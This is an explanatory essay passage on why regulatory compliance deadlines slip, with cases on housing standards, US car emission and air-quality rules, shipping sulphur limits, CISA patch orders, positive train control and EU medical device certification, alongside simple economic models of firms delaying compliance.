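The day after the Scottish deadline, the standard changed from a target into a continuing requirement, according to WiredGov's *Social housing improvements* (2015). The share of homes that met it later fell from 87% in 2020/21 to 73% in 2021/22, because new requirements for linked smoke and heat alarms and for electrical inspections came due in February and March 2022 and many landlords had not finished the work.

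Compliance has since mostly recovered. The Scottish Housing Regulator's *National Report on the Scottish Social Housing Charter* (2026) puts it at 90% in March 2026, almost the same as at the deadline eleven years earlier. But since the deadline, exemptions and abeyances have halved, to about 4% of homes, while outright failures have risen from 1.2% to 6.5%. The regulator still finds landlords who have misreported their compliance, according to Inside Housing's *Regulator highlights risk of systemic failure in Scottish homelessness services*.

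The department had expected the number of failing social homes in England to fall to 124,000 by March 2014 and to zero by 2018–19. The survey found 578,000 in 2014 and 490,000 in 2018. The share of social homes that failed fell from 20% in 2010 to 15% in 2012, then more slowly to 12% in 2018. By 2023 it was about 10%, and in 2026 the Commons housing committee found that progress had almost stopped.

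A landlord can repair homes every year without reducing the number that fail the standard, because other homes wear out. Suppose the landlord with 1,000 flats has 80 below the standard on the compliance date, and another 40 drop below it each year as roofs and boilers age. If she repairs 40 a year, she will still have 80 failing after ten years and 400 repairs. To clear the 80 in four years, she must repair 60 a year, then 40 a year for as long as she owns the building. If she had reached zero on the compliance date and then stopped repairing, 120 flats would be failing three years later.

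A programme with an end date tends to fund the catching up and neglect the 40 a year. In July 2009 the department's own analysis found that the Major Repairs Allowance was 24% below what councils and their management companies needed to meet the standard. Their projected backlog at 2010 was over £6 billion, though this included some other major repairs. UK Parliament's *Report on Decent Homes programme published* (2010) records MPs' warning that the department must not let improved homes fall back into disrepair. The journalist Neil Merrick noted that by 2018–19, when landlords were due to finish the last homes, some they had improved earlier might need work again.

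The councils that signed long contracts with private firms had some protection against this. Those contracts generally required the firm to maintain the homes to a set standard for about 30 years, so the firm still had to repair them after the 2010 deadline.

Recurring deadlines for each home are another way to make sure a standard stays met. Scottish landlords must check gas appliances every year and electrical installations every five years, and a missed check puts that home in breach whether or not it met the standard in 2015. In 2025/26 landlords met the gas requirements for 99.9% of homes and missed 449 checks. But they missed the five-year date for 28,528 electrical inspections, nearly nine tenths of them in council homes, and one landlord missed 6,531. Landlords most often blamed difficulty getting into people's homes. The regulator replied that they are still responsible for arranging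 the inspections, and it is pressing 11 of them for urgent plans to catch up.

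## Why firms comply early or wait for the deadline to move

Some owners who could comply on time choose not to. Suppose a landlord in the invented country needs a fire alarm that costs £100,000. If she installs it a year late, keeping the money for that year is worth £8,000 to her at an interest rate of 8%. If the date stands, she thinks there is a 60% chance that an inspector will catch her and fine her £20,000. She also thinks there is a 10% chance that parliament will extend the date, in which case nobody pays a fine.

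Her expected fine is 0.9 × 0.6 × £20,000, or £10,800. That is more than the £8,000 she would gain by waiting, so she fits the alarm. If she hears rumours of an extension and raises her estimate of its probability to 50%, her expected fine drops to £6,000 and she waits. She would wait at any estimate above one in three.

More generally, let C be the cost of compliance, r the yearly cost of money, q the probability of an extension, e the probability of punishment if the date stands, and F the fine. Waiting a year pays when

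rC > (1 − q) × e × F

A regulator who sees that firms expect an extension could raise the fine or inspect more often, but this works only up to a point. When q is 0.5, the landlord complies if the fine is above about £26,700, or if her chance of being caught is above 80%. Once q passes 0.6, a £20,000 fine won't make her comply even if she is certain to be caught.

The model leaves out reputation, liability and competition, which all matter in practice. A housing association that wants to borrow cheaply or win council contracts may comply early to protect its reputation. Liability can matter more than the fine. If a tenant dies in a fire, a court may award damages far above £20,000, and an extension may not protect the landlord from the claim. A firm that complies early has higher costs than its competitors for a while, but it may also win customers who want the safer product.

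Falling costs are a strong reason to wait. If the landlord expects alarms to be 10% cheaper next year, waiting is worth about £18,000 to her, while her expected fine is only £12,000 even if the date is certain to stand. Glazer and Lave (1995), in *Regulation by Prices and by Command*, apply this reasoning to pollution. Under a tax of $1 a unit, a $1,000 device that removes 1,000 units a year would save a firm $1,000 a year in tax, but the firm may still pay the tax for now and hope that the device gets cheaper. They argue that a government that wants the investment made now may therefore do better to order it than to tax pollution.

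### When the firms decide whether the date moves

The value of q depends on how many owners are late, although this section has treated it as fixed so far. If 40 of the 800 blocks have no alarm on the compliance date, the ministry can fine their owners or close the buildings. If 600 have none, closing them would force thousands of families out of their homes, and the minister will probably extend the date.

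As a simplification, suppose the chance of an extension equals the share of owners who are late. If owners expect 30% to be late, each is better off complying, and hardly anyone is late. But if they expect 40%, each is better off waiting, and 800 blocks are not ready at the deadline. Because the same law with the same fine can produce either result, a minister who talks publicly about "flexibility" can shift many owners from complying to waiting.

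A fixed deadline can create what economists call a time-inconsistency problem. Before the date, the government's best policy is to promise strict enforcement so that firms comply. If firms reach the date without complying, the government's best policy is to relent, because enforcement would now hurt the public too. Firms can foresee this, so they don't believe the promise.

*Enforcing Time Inconsistent Government Regulations* (Kleit, 1988) describes how the US Congress set fuel economy standards in 1975 for cars sold from 1978 onwards, which gave carmakers years to redesign their cars. In 1984 and 1985 carmakers asked for relief for the coming model years, and the government granted it just as those years began. By then it was too late to redesign anything. If the government had refused, the firms could have complied only by restricting which cars they sold, which would have cost much more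 than redesigning them in time.

Hepburn, Helm and Mash (2004), in *Time-inconsistent environmental policy and optimal delegation*, point out that a high carbon tax encourages firms to invest in cleaner technology, but once they have invested, the government is tempted to cut the tax to make energy cheaper. A firm that expects this may never invest. Firms that comply early therefore have to worry both that the government will excuse their rivals and that it will remove the reward for moving first.

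In *Strategic responses to automobile emissions control*, Yao (1988) analysed the American car emission rules as a game between a regulator and an industry that knows more than the regulator about what it can achieve technically. A carmaker that invests heavily and succeeds reveals that a strict standard is feasible, and may get a stricter one next time. It may therefore do better to hold back its research, even if it has no hope of an extension. Kleit noted that earlier work of this kind, including a 1985 paper by Yao, assumed that the government could commit to enforcing its standard, an assumption his own model drops.

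In Kleit's model, a firm can improve its product in two stages. Early improvement F costs aF², and late improvement H costs bH², where b is generally larger than a because last-minute work is more expensive. Between the two stages, the government confirms the standard or lowers it. A president who can overrule the regulator will require only a fixed amount more than the firm has already achieved. A firm that has done nothing therefore gets a lower standard, and if it is sure this will happen, it does no early work.

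If the firm is unsure, it does some. Let p be the probability that the president can step in. In the last round of the game, the firm makes this fraction of the ideal early investment:

(1 − p)(a + b) ÷ (a + (1 − p)b)

Suppose late work costs three times as much as early work. The firm then makes 80% of the ideal investment at p = 0.5 and still makes about 31% at p = 0.9. This is more encouraging than the case of the landlord, who either buys the alarm or doesn't, because a carmaker can hedge by doing part of the work early. If last-minute work is expensive enough, the carmaker will make most of the early investment even when the deadline is fairly doubtful.

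The problem arises because the president can grant relief when enforcing the deadline would be unreasonable. Kleit's solution relies on the regulator, which he assumes always wants to enforce because it answers to the congressional committee that wrote the law. Firms can't be sure whether the president is strong enough to overrule the regulator. Even a president who could grant relief may refuse it in the first round, because granting it would show firms that they need not invest early in the second. This works only if the firm has already done enough that the president can accept the consequences of refusing. A later version, *Enforcing Time-Inconsistent Regulation* (Kleit 1992), argues that administrative procedures can serve as a commitment device. A slow, awkward procedure for changing a date is usually considered a defect of government, but it can make the date more believable.

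All this applies only to firms that could comply if they tried. Others can't, because the equipment or the specification does not exist yet, and a regulator often can't tell them from firms that are choosing to wait.

### The 1975 car standards

The US Clean Air Act of 1970 is a good test of these ideas because Congress set deadlines that nobody knew how to meet, an approach known as technology forcing. Cars had to emit 90% less carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons from the 1975 models, and 90% less nitrogen oxides from the 1976 models. The president of General Motors wrote that, as far as the company knew, this was not technologically possible in the time available. Edmund Muskie, the senator who was the Act's main author, said Congress should first decide what public health required, even if that meant asking industry for what seemed impossible. Moore quotes both men in *The 1990 Clean Air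 Act Amendments*.

The Act allowed the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to suspend the standards for one year if the technology was not available and the manufacturer had tried in good faith to meet them. The good-faith condition was a sensible answer to the time-inconsistency problem, since a firm that had done nothing could not count on relief. But it worked only as well as the EPA could judge effort, and the companies knew far more about their own laboratories than the agency did.

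Several carmakers applied for a suspension, and in May 1972 the EPA's head, William Ruckelshaus, refused. They went to court, and in February 1973 a federal appeals court sent the decision back to him in *International Harvester v. Ruckelshaus*. The court held that the risks of wrongly refusing a suspension were greater than those of wrongly granting one. In theory the EPA could shut down the car industry in 1974 if its cars failed, but the judges wrote that "this authority would undoubtedly never be exercised", since about one American job in seven depended on car production.

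This is the time-inconsistency problem, and a court described it more than a year before the cars were due. The judges also saw that relaxing the standard could put a firm that had moved early at a disadvantage. Ford seemed to be ahead of General Motors in developing catalysts. If any of the three big companies failed to meet the standard in 1974, the government would probably relax it to suit the slowest, and Ford would have paid to equip its factories for a stricter standard than its rivals had to meet. The court used this as an argument for suspending the standard early. A carmaker reading the judgment could also have concluded that it was safer to let a rival comply first.

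In April 1973 Ruckelshaus granted the year's suspension. More delays followed.

| Decision | Hydrocarbons | Carbon monoxide | Nitrogen oxides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 Act | 1975 models | 1975 models | 1976 models |
| EPA suspensions, 1973 | 1976 | 1976 | 1977 |
| Act of Congress, 1974 | 1977 | 1977 | 1978 |
| EPA suspension, 1975 | 1978 | 1978 | 1978 |
| 1977 amendments | 1980 | 1981 | 1981, with a weaker limit |

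The law failed if judged by its deadlines. The hydrocarbon standard took effect five years late and the carbon monoxide standard six years late, and Congress more than doubled the permitted level of nitrogen oxides. The deadlines moved several times, so a firm that guessed in 1971 that they would move was right.

Carmakers still fitted catalytic converters, exhaust devices that turn pollutants into less harmful gases, to most new cars in 1975. That was the original deadline year, although the standard the converters were meant to achieve did not yet apply. Ruckelshaus had set interim standards for 1975, stricter in California than elsewhere. According to the National Academies' *State and Federal Standards for Mobile-Source Emissions* (2006), the two-way catalyst, which treats hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide, arrived that year, and the three-way catalyst, which also treats nitrogen oxides,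 arrived in 1981.

Manufacturers probably wouldn't have fitted converters without the law, because a converter costs money and does nothing for the driver who pays for it. The record from before 1970 also suggests that the industry wouldn't have hurried. The US government had sued the carmakers for allegedly colluding to keep clean technology off the market. According to a timeline from MIT OpenCourseWare, the settlement barred them from exchanging unpublished policy on pollution control devices or making joint statements to regulators. In the model, one late firm has a small effect on q, but an industry that agrees to be late together can nearly set its value.

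Outside suppliers suffer from an unreliable programme too. California at first required only devices that already existed, and independent companies developed four of them, but the carmakers used none. Many of the developers then left the field, saying that California's process was too unreliable to justify the investment, according to an article from the Air & Waste Management Association (2009). These companies faced no fine, but they needed the deadline to create customers, so any sign of delay reduced the value of their product.

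### The air-quality deadlines

The same Act set deadlines for the air itself. The EPA fixed maximum concentrations for the main pollutants, and each state had to write a plan to get below them by 1975, or by 1977 with an extension. Reed (1985), in *Marking Time*, reports the result for oxidants, the main ingredient of smog. In late 1977 the country had 105 urban areas with more than 200,000 people, and only Honolulu met the standard. (Spokane did not have enough data to tell.)

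Congress moved the date to 1982, or to 1987 for places with the worst smog if they adopted extra measures such as testing exhaust from cars already on the road. It also threatened to ban the construction of large new sources of pollution in states that fell behind, and to withhold their federal highway money. These penalties were so severe that the EPA avoided imposing them for much of the next decade.

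States needed approval for their revised plans by July 1979, and only Wyoming got it for its whole plan. Many other states submitted clearly inadequate plans. The law apparently required the EPA to reject these and write its own, but it had neither the staff nor the political support to do so. Instead it invented "conditional approval", which let a state count as having a plan while it corrected the faults. When many areas also missed the 1982 deadline, the EPA first proposed to reject their plans and ban construction, then decided that areas with an approved plan only had to revise it. In 1984 it sent notices covering 36 areas and gave the states a year.

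This rewarded states for submitting optimistic plans. Reed points out that California admitted that some of its areas could not meet the 1987 date, and so faced closer scrutiny of its efforts. A state with equally bad air and a plan that promised success avoided both the scrutiny and the building ban, at least until 1987, and other states probably noticed.

Congress had also tried to remove the gain from delay. From 1979, large polluters that missed their own deadlines were to pay a penalty equal to what they had saved by being late. The landlord's example shows why this may not be enough. If her fine equals her £8,000 gain, and she faces a 60% chance of punishment and a 10% chance of an extension, the expected fine is only £4,320. The fine would have to be at least £14,800 to outweigh the gain. A penalty equal to the gain works only if punishment is close to certain, and it was far from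 certain. The EPA did not issue the rules for calculating the penalty until 1980, a year after the deadline the penalty was meant to enforce. It started 23 cases in 1984, more than in the previous three years together.

When the 1987 deadline passed, roughly half of Americans lived in places that failed at least one of the health standards. Muskie, by then out of office, angrily accused the EPA in *Reflections on a Quarter Century of Environmental Activism* (1988) of treating the deadlines as illusory and second-guessing an elected Congress. He thought the old law's main problem was regulators' lack of courage. That seems too simple, because the EPA was avoiding penalties that would have stopped construction across much of urban America. If a braver administrator had imposed them, Congress would probably have changed the law again.

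Congress did change it in 1990. Moore, a former lawyer for the Senate committee that handled the Act, argued that the new dates were not really deadlines. An area that missed its date had to revise its plan and then got a new date up to five years away, or ten if the EPA agreed, and the law did not limit how often this could happen. In the smoggiest areas, polluters faced a possible fee of $5,000 for each excess ton, while controls in places like Los Angeles cost up to $39,100 a ton. Moore concluded that some companies might find it cheaper to stay out of compliance. But he was comparing the fee with the top of the cost range, and any company that could cut a ton for less than $5,000 would still save money by doing so.

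### Whether missed deadlines were worth setting

In his 1984 essay *Pollution Deadlines and the Coalition for Failure*, the political scientist R. Shep Melnick argued that unrealistic deadlines survive because they suit almost everyone except those who have to meet them. Members of Congress can vote for clean air by a certain year, and later help a local factory that can't comply in time. Environmental groups get a date they can sue to enforce. The officials who have to carry out the law get the blame when the date passes.

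Schoenbrod (1983) reached a similar view in *Goals Statutes or Rules Statutes*, after working as a lawyer for an environmental group that tried to make the Act succeed. He thought the Act let its supporters take credit for clean air while distancing themselves from the cost. Congress had promised healthy air without saying which factories or drivers would have to change. He wanted Congress itself to write emission limits for the major industries.

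*Regulatory Background on the U.S. Mobile Source Emission Control Program*, by MECA, a trade body for makers of emission controls, notes that Congress had already specified the limits, deadlines and enforcement programme for new cars in the 1970 law. I think this explains much of the difference between the two halves of the Act. There were only a few manufacturers, they knew exactly what their cars had to achieve, and they could not sell a model that failed its test.

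 A state trying to clean the air over a city had to deal with thousands of sources, some of them in other states.

A deadline can be missed and still achieve its purpose, which is the reply to Melnick. Gerard and Lester Lave (not the Charles Lave of the 1995 paper) studied the introduction of the converters in *Implementing technology-forcing policies* (2005), and they credit the 1970 requirements with forcing the technology, despite the delays. Moore, despite his complaints about 1990, agrees that the carmakers eventually met the standards, apart from the one that Congress had relaxed. Air quality also improved, with breaches of the health standards markedly rarer and less severe by 1988, even though Americans were driving nearly a trillion more miles a year than in 1970. Cars on the road today are 99% cleaner than in 1970, according to Resilience's *How California's war on smog and its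 ambitious car pollution rules made* (2026), though much of that comes from later standards.

Technology forcing does not always work this well. Gerard and Lave (2007), in *Experiments in technology forcing*, compared the car emission rules with a 1969 plan to require airbags, which applied to the same manufacturers at almost the same time. They attribute the quite different results to how regulators implemented the two policies. Airbags did not become compulsory in all new passenger cars until the 1998 models.

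Melnick's argument seems right about the air-quality deadlines and mostly wrong about the car standards. Neither side can show whether a realistic date would have worked better. If Congress had originally chosen 1980 and kept to it, Ford would not have had to worry about being early, and the country might have had the same converters. But the carmakers might also have started five years later and then asked to extend the deadline to 1985.

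### The shipping sulphur limit

On 1 January 2020 the limit on sulphur in the fuel that ships burn on the open sea fell from 3.5% to 0.5%. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency, had adopted the 0.5% limit in 2008, with a review to decide whether it should start in 2020 or 2025. Member governments confirmed the 2020 date in October 2016.

Shipowners had good reason to hope for a postponement. In early January 2020 compliant fuel cost around $300 a tonne more than the old kind in Singapore, so a ship burning 30 tonnes a day could save about $9,000 a day by cheating. But governments have to circulate an amendment to the treaty for at least six months before they adopt it, and it can't take effect until at least 16 months after that. Once less than 22 months remained, in early 2018, the probability of postponement, q, was therefore close to zero, and everyone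 could check this by reading the treaty. This is a good example of the commitment Kleit had in mind.

Enforcement was also easier than it had been for cars. From 1 March 2020 ships could not carry the old fuel for their own use unless they had a scrubber, a device that removes sulphur from the exhaust. An inspector in port could therefore check the tank, without having to prove what the ship had burned at sea. Detaining one ship mostly hurts its owner, because another ship can carry the cargo. Most owners only had to buy a different fuel. Refiners had to do much of the preparation, and they could charge more for the low-sulphur fuel.

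The IMO received just 55 reports during 2020 of ships unable to find compliant fuel, in a world fleet of more than 60,000. This is good evidence that supplies were adequate, but not that few ships cheated, since a captain who secretly burned the old fuel would be unlikely to report it. Satellite images provide an independent check because ship exhaust leaves bright lines in low clouds. Tianle Yuan and colleagues (2022) found that these lines had fallen to their lowest frequency in decades. They attributed the fall to both the fuel rule and the pandemic, which reduced shipping that year, so the compliance rate can't be worked out from their study. The pandemic also made compliance easier by cutting demand for fuel, and the price gap between compliant and old fuel shrank to a fraction of its January level within months.

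### CISA's repair deadlines

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) sets much shorter deadlines. In November 2021 it ordered civilian federal agencies to fix every software flaw on its list of flaws that attackers are known to be using. Agencies had two weeks by default for recent flaws and six months for those identified before 2021, and CISA could shorten the time for serious ones. In July 2025 it gave agencies one day to fix a flaw in Citrix equipment that people use to connect to office networks. If no fix exists, agencies generally have to stop using the product.

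Each flaw has its own deadline, so missing one does not put pressure on CISA to move the rest. The list grew by 245 flaws in 2025, to 1,484. Agencies face no fine for being late, so under the simple model they would always wait. But they have to report their progress, and attackers may break into an agency that leaves a known flaw open, even if CISA has extended the deadline.

CISA reported in 2023 that agencies repaired listed flaws an average of nine days faster than other flaws, and 36 days faster on internet-facing systems. In 2024, the security ratings firm Bitsight found that organisations of all kinds took a median of 174 days to repair listed flaws and 621 days to repair others. Federal agencies were 56% more likely than other organisations to meet CISA's deadlines. Organisations in the full sample repaired more than 60% of listed flaws late, but most of these organisations were not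 bound by the order.

These comparisons probably exaggerate the effect of the deadlines. Flaws are listed because attackers are using them, so a competent security team would hurry to fix them anyway. Bitsight also sees only what is visible from the internet, and federal agencies differ from other organisations in more than their legal duties. The gap between federal agencies and other organisations is better evidence than the gap between listed and unlisted flaws, because it compares how different organisations handle the same list.

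Very short deadlines also leave little time to check the work. In September 2025 CISA gave agencies about a day to update certain Cisco firewalls that attackers were exploiting. In November it reported that agencies had marked some devices as "patched" after installing a version that was still vulnerable.

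## When the means of compliance are not ready

A landlord who could fit a fire alarm on time but would rather keep her money is unwilling to comply. If she is ready to pay but no installer will take the job, she is unable to comply. Either way, her building has no alarm at the deadline, but a bigger fine can change her behaviour only if she is unwilling.

The technology may not exist yet, or it may work only in a laboratory. There may be too few suppliers, or too few people with the right skills, such as engineers who can strengthen a hospital against earthquakes. If the law requires a certificate, there may be too few organisations qualified to issue one. The regulator may not have finished its rules.

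An owner who is unwilling to comply at first may be unable to comply later. If she puts off ordering the equipment she needs and many others do the same, suppliers may not be able to fill all the orders before the deadline.

### How a queue forms

Suppose 1,000 buildings need work, contractors can finish 200 a year and the rule allows five years. That is just enough time if the contractors start on the first day and are never idle. If the owners wait two years before ordering, contractors can finish only 600 buildings in the three years left, and at least 400 will be late even if every owner is by then eager to comply.

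If N buildings need work, contractors finish k a year, the rule allows T years and owners wait w years, the number of late buildings is

N − k(T − w)

or zero if this is negative. Owners as a group can therefore wait T − N/k years without harm. At 200 buildings a year they can't wait at all. At 250 a year they can wait one year, and a two-year wait leaves 250 buildings late.

To finish everything in the last three years, contractors would need to work two-thirds faster than usual. They could hire more people, but they have little reason to train staff for a rush that ends on the compliance date. They may have laid people off during the two quiet years, in which case more than 400 buildings will be late.

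Adding contractors doesn't help if something else is causing the delay. Suppose each finished building also needs a certificate, and inspectors can check only 150 a year. After five years, at most 750 buildings will have certificates, however fast the contractors work. A government that based the deadline on how long contractors said they needed would set it more than a year and a half too early.

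### Positive train control

In September 2008 a commuter train in Los Angeles passed a red signal and hit a freight train, killing 25 people and injuring more than 100. The next month Congress ordered railroads to install positive train control on their main passenger lines, and on main lines carrying certain toxic chemicals, by 31 December 2015. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, had recommended the technology since 1969.

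Positive train control stops a train automatically if the driver makes certain mistakes. A computer on the locomotive tracks the train's position by satellite or from transponders in the track, and receives signals and speed limits by radio. If the train is about to pass a red signal, the system warns the driver and then applies the brakes. It must also prevent derailments caused by speeding, and stop trains from entering work zones or running through a switch left in the wrong position. It is not designed to prevent accidents at road crossings or deaths from trespassing, which is the leading cause of death on American railways.

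The railroads needed more than 20 major components, including some that did not exist in 2008, and nobody had designed them to work together in this way. Two years before the deadline, Congress's auditors at the GAO reported that most railroads would probably miss it. GAO's *Positive Train Control* (2015), published four months before the deadline, found that 20 of the 29 railroads interviewed expected to finish one to five years late, and three more could not give a date. Five expected to equip their own tracks on time, and one had an exception because its trains ran slowly. The regulator, the Federal Railroad Administration, also told Congress in its *Positive Train Control Status Report* (2015) that a majority of railroads would miss the deadline.

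By the end of 2014, freight railroads had fully or partly equipped 13,110 locomotives, up from 2,623 in 2011, and had 9,936 left to equip. They probably would not have spent so much on compliance if they had hoped to escape the rule.

### What the railroads lacked

The most serious shortage was of working software. The largest freight railroads had chosen a system that depended on a central office server. They had expected to have the server in 2014, but it was still in final testing a year later. Four of the five railroads that expected to be on time were using other systems. Testing also took longer than planned, because fixing one component often meant changing and retesting others. One small railroad found thousands of defects. In one year, laboratory tests of the locomotive software revealed two faults serious enough to halt trials on trains in regular service.

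There were also few suppliers. According to industry representatives, two companies made the servers, two made the locomotive computers and three made the trackside equipment. Smaller railroads complained that these companies served the largest customers first. One said no one returned its calls until a large railroad intervened, and another said some of its costs had tripled.

Trains and trackside equipment communicate by radio, so each railroad needed the right to use particular frequencies. The seven largest freight companies formed a consortium to buy licences. In April 2015 more than half of the commuter railroads still had no frequencies, according to their trade association. Some of the smaller railroads hoped to lease them from the large ones.

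The railroads also had to put up thousands of radio poles. In 2013 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses the airwaves, learned that freight railroads had installed about 10,000 poles without the required reviews of effects on the environment and on historic and tribal sites. It asked them to stop building. They lost at least a year before agreeing with the FCC on a faster procedure. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Railroads, Shippers, Labor, and Retailers Agree that the Positive Train Control Deadline* (2015) counted this among the delays that federal agencies had caused. That is only partly fair, since the railroads had skipped the reviews. But the rail regulator had not foreseen the problem either, and began working on it only in 2013.

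Even a railroad that had all its equipment depended on other railroads to finish. American railroads run many of their trains on each other's tracks, and the law requires every train on an equipped line to work with the system there. One large company had 260 "tenants" (railroads that use another's track) and had to decide which of them needed the equipment. By May 2015 it had identified four that did and was still assessing the others. A tenant that had equipped its locomotives also had to wait for the owner of the track.

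Finally, the Federal Railroad Administration had to approve a safety plan for each system, and these plans could exceed 5,000 pages. Its rules allow 180 days for a review, but the first took about seven months. The agency had 13 people giving railroads technical support, and 21 of the 29 railroads were worried about its capacity. Their worry was mostly about the future, because only two final plans had arrived by late July 2015.

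Lack of money also caused some of the delay. Five of the 13 commuter railroads interviewed were short of funds and thought that bridge repairs and other maintenance should come first. None of the big freight companies gave funding as a reason. A commuter railroad that repairs a weak bridge before installing new electronics is somewhere between unwilling and unable to comply, and it may also be making passengers safer.

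### The threatened shutdown

In the autumn of 2015, several railroads warned that they would, or might, stop running trains on 1 January. In a letter quoted by Agri-Pulse's *Implementation schedule for safety system could halt rail service*, the chief executive of BNSF, one of the largest freight companies, wrote that it had "serious questions" about knowingly breaking the law by running trains on unequipped lines. The fine for wilfully failing to complete a section of track was modest, at about $25,000. The railroads were more concerned about losing their insurance, being sued after an accident, and laws that protect workers from having to break safety rules.

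The railroads' customers took the warning seriously. Water companies feared running out of disinfectant, and fertiliser makers said that farmers could miss the planting season. The Senate Commerce Committee calculated that Congress had only until the end of October to act, because railroads would start clearing dangerous cargo from the network weeks before the deadline.

The threat also suited the railroads. In the 1973 case described in the previous section, an appeals court doubted that any official would shut down the car industry. The railroads were threatening to shut themselves down, which put even more pressure on Congress. But they had better grounds than the carmakers, since the legal risks were real and they had already spent more than $5.5 billion on the system.

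Congress also had no intermediate option, because it had not acted on the auditors' 2013 suggestion to let the regulator extend the deadline for individual lines where a railroad could show the need. By late 2015 it had to either move the date for everyone or keep it and see whether the railroads would do what they had said.

Of the 29 railroads interviewed, 27 wanted an extension, but they disagreed about what kind. Fourteen wanted the same new date for everybody, partly because railroads sharing a track would struggle to work to different deadlines. Nine preferred separate decisions, and some of them feared that a blanket extension would let others delay. Three wanted a blanket extension followed by individual ones. One large freight company raised a concern similar to Ford's about the catalyst, arguing that the first railroad to finish would suffer if faults in the new system slowed its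 trains. Several railroads said that their timetables for finishing the work would be the same whatever Congress did.

Roll Call's *Railroad Shutoff Threats Complicate Train Technology Deadline* (2015) reports that by early October the leaders in both chambers had agreed on a three-year extension but not on which bill should contain it. The extension became law on 29 October, two days before the committee's practical deadline. The law followed the plan that only three of the railroads had favoured.

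In May 2015 a train in Philadelphia took a section of track too fast and derailed, killing eight people. The railroad had not yet started using positive train control there, and the accident investigators said the system would have prevented the crash.

### Three more years, then up to two on conditions

The new law moved the deadline to 31 December 2018 for everyone. A railroad could then get up to two more years if it satisfied the regulator on six points, which the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Statement on Positive Train Control Implementation* sets out. It had to show that it had:

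1. installed all the hardware in its plan by the end of 2018;
2. acquired all the radio spectrum it needed by the same date;
3. trained its staff wherever it was testing or using the system;
4. made enough progress with testing. The seven largest freight companies and Amtrak, the national passenger railroad, had to be using the system, or testing it on trains in regular service, over most of the routes they controlled. Other railroads needed to begin such tests on only one section, or meet a substitute condition approved by the regulator;
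5. adopted a schedule for finishing as soon as practicable, and by the end of 2020 at the latest;
6. promised in writing to comply fully by the date in that schedule.

These conditions were strictest for the work a railroad controlled most. It had to finish buying hardware and training staff by 2018, because it could do both without waiting for every neighbour to be ready. The extra two years were mainly for tasks that depended on others, such as getting a tenant's software to work or getting the railroad's safety plan approved.

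Each railroad also had to state how much hardware it would install by the end of each year. The regulator could fine railroads for missing their own targets, and did so in 2017 and 2018. According to the U.S. Code's *Implementation of positive train control systems* (2018), the regulator could demand missing information but could not approve or reject the revised plans as a whole. A railroad could therefore set itself easy targets for the early years, but it would then have more to install before the end of 2018.

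In May 2017 the regulator began writing to railroads that seemed likely to miss the deadline and not qualify for an extension. It identified them by comparing the hardware each had installed with the total in its plan, and it raised the threshold as the deadline approached. When it sent the first letters, 17 railroads were below the 50% threshold. By August 2018 the threshold was 90%, and nine railroads, all commuter lines, were below it. *Positive Train Control* (Fleming 2018), testimony to Congress by a director at the auditors' office, gives these figures.

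The fourth condition proved the most flexible. Sixteen of the smaller railroads planned to meet it with a substitute, which for 12 of them was early testing in the field or laboratory. Officials had told the auditors that moving from the first field tests to tests on trains in regular service took about two years on average. A railroad that began field tests in December 2018 could therefore expect to begin testing on trains in regular service around December 2020, when all the work was due to be finished.

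A backlog also formed at the regulator. By early September 2018 only one railroad had applied for the extra time. By the end of the year 33 had applied, 18 of them in December, and the regulator had approved nine. The wait did not harm applicants, because the law automatically extended a railroad's deadline until it received an answer. Officials at first refused to read draft applications because they had no time, but they later found that doing so saved time by improving the final versions.

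| Date | Railroads fully complete | Progress by the others |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2018 | 4 of 41 | The system was working on 71% of the required route miles |
| End of 2019 | 4 of 42 | More than three quarters were in advanced testing or had finished their own track |
| 29 December 2020 | 41 of 41 | The system was working on all 57,536 route miles |

Many railroads came closer to finishing during 2019, although the number that were complete did not change, according to GAO's *Positive Train Control* (2020). By the end of that year, 17 of the 31 railroads that had to make their systems work with another railroad's had done so with at least one. A railroad counted as complete only when every train on its lines could use the system, so the total could stay the same even if the extension had helped dozens of railroads get nearly ready. The share of route miles is a better guide to passengers'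 safety, since trains had protection on 71% of the network when only a tenth of railroads had finished.

The Federal Railroad Administration (2020) announced completion two days before the final deadline, and said that the government had provided about $3.4 billion in grants and loans. The conditions' contribution is harder to judge. In 2015, the 20 railroads that gave the auditors a late date all expected to finish by the end of 2020, so they might have done the same work on the same timetable without the conditions. But big technical projects often overrun their forecasts, and officials thought that most railroads underestimated the time needed for testing. SEPTA in Philadelphia and Caltrain near San Francisco had expected to equip their own tracks in 2015, and both had to ask for more time in 2018. The yearly targets and the fixed end date therefore probably prevented some further delay.

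### Too few certifiers for medical devices

The railroads' biggest problem was the technology. In Europe, medical device makers already had working products, which many had sold for years, but they could not get new certificates fast enough.

The EU's Medical Device Regulation became law in 2017 and required stronger clinical evidence for products ranging from surgical instruments to pacemakers. For all but the simplest devices, an independent certifier, called a notified body, must check that the manufacturer complies. The certifiers needed new approval under the regulation before they could start. Mondaq's *The EU Medical Device Shake‑Up*, a legal commentary, attributes the resulting backlog to the certifiers' limited capacity, strict rules without clear guidance, and the lack of a lasting exemption for devices already on sale.

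The EU has postponed the regulation's deadlines more than once. The original compliance date was May 2020, but the EU moved it to May 2021 because of the pandemic. Manufacturers could keep using certificates issued under the old rules until May 2024 at the latest. In March 2023, when about three dozen certifiers had been approved, the EU extended that limit to the end of 2027 for the riskier devices and the end of 2028 for most others.

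According to the European Commission, more than 20,000 old certificates were due to expire by May 2024, but by October 2022 manufacturers had made about 8,100 applications under the new rules and certifiers had issued about 2,000 certificates. At that pace, the certifiers expected to have issued about 7,000 by the deadline.

About 6,000 applications were waiting for a certifier, but most of the old certificates had no application to replace them. Some manufacturers had probably decided to stop selling a product, others may have failed to find a certifier that would take them, and others had presumably put off applying. The 2023 extension was meant to separate these groups by giving extra time only to manufacturers that applied by May 2024 and signed an agreement with a certifier by September 2024.

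Further extensions alone would not remove the queue, because the new certificates expire too. If there are 20,000 of them and each lasts five years, certifiers must renew 4,000 a year indefinitely, on top of assessing new products. In December 2025 the Commission proposed replacing the fixed five-year term with continuing reviews based on risk. The proposal would also put some products in lower risk classes and reduce routine audits to one every two years, according to Mondaq's *Life Sciences Outlook 2026*. These changes would reduce the certifiers' workload.

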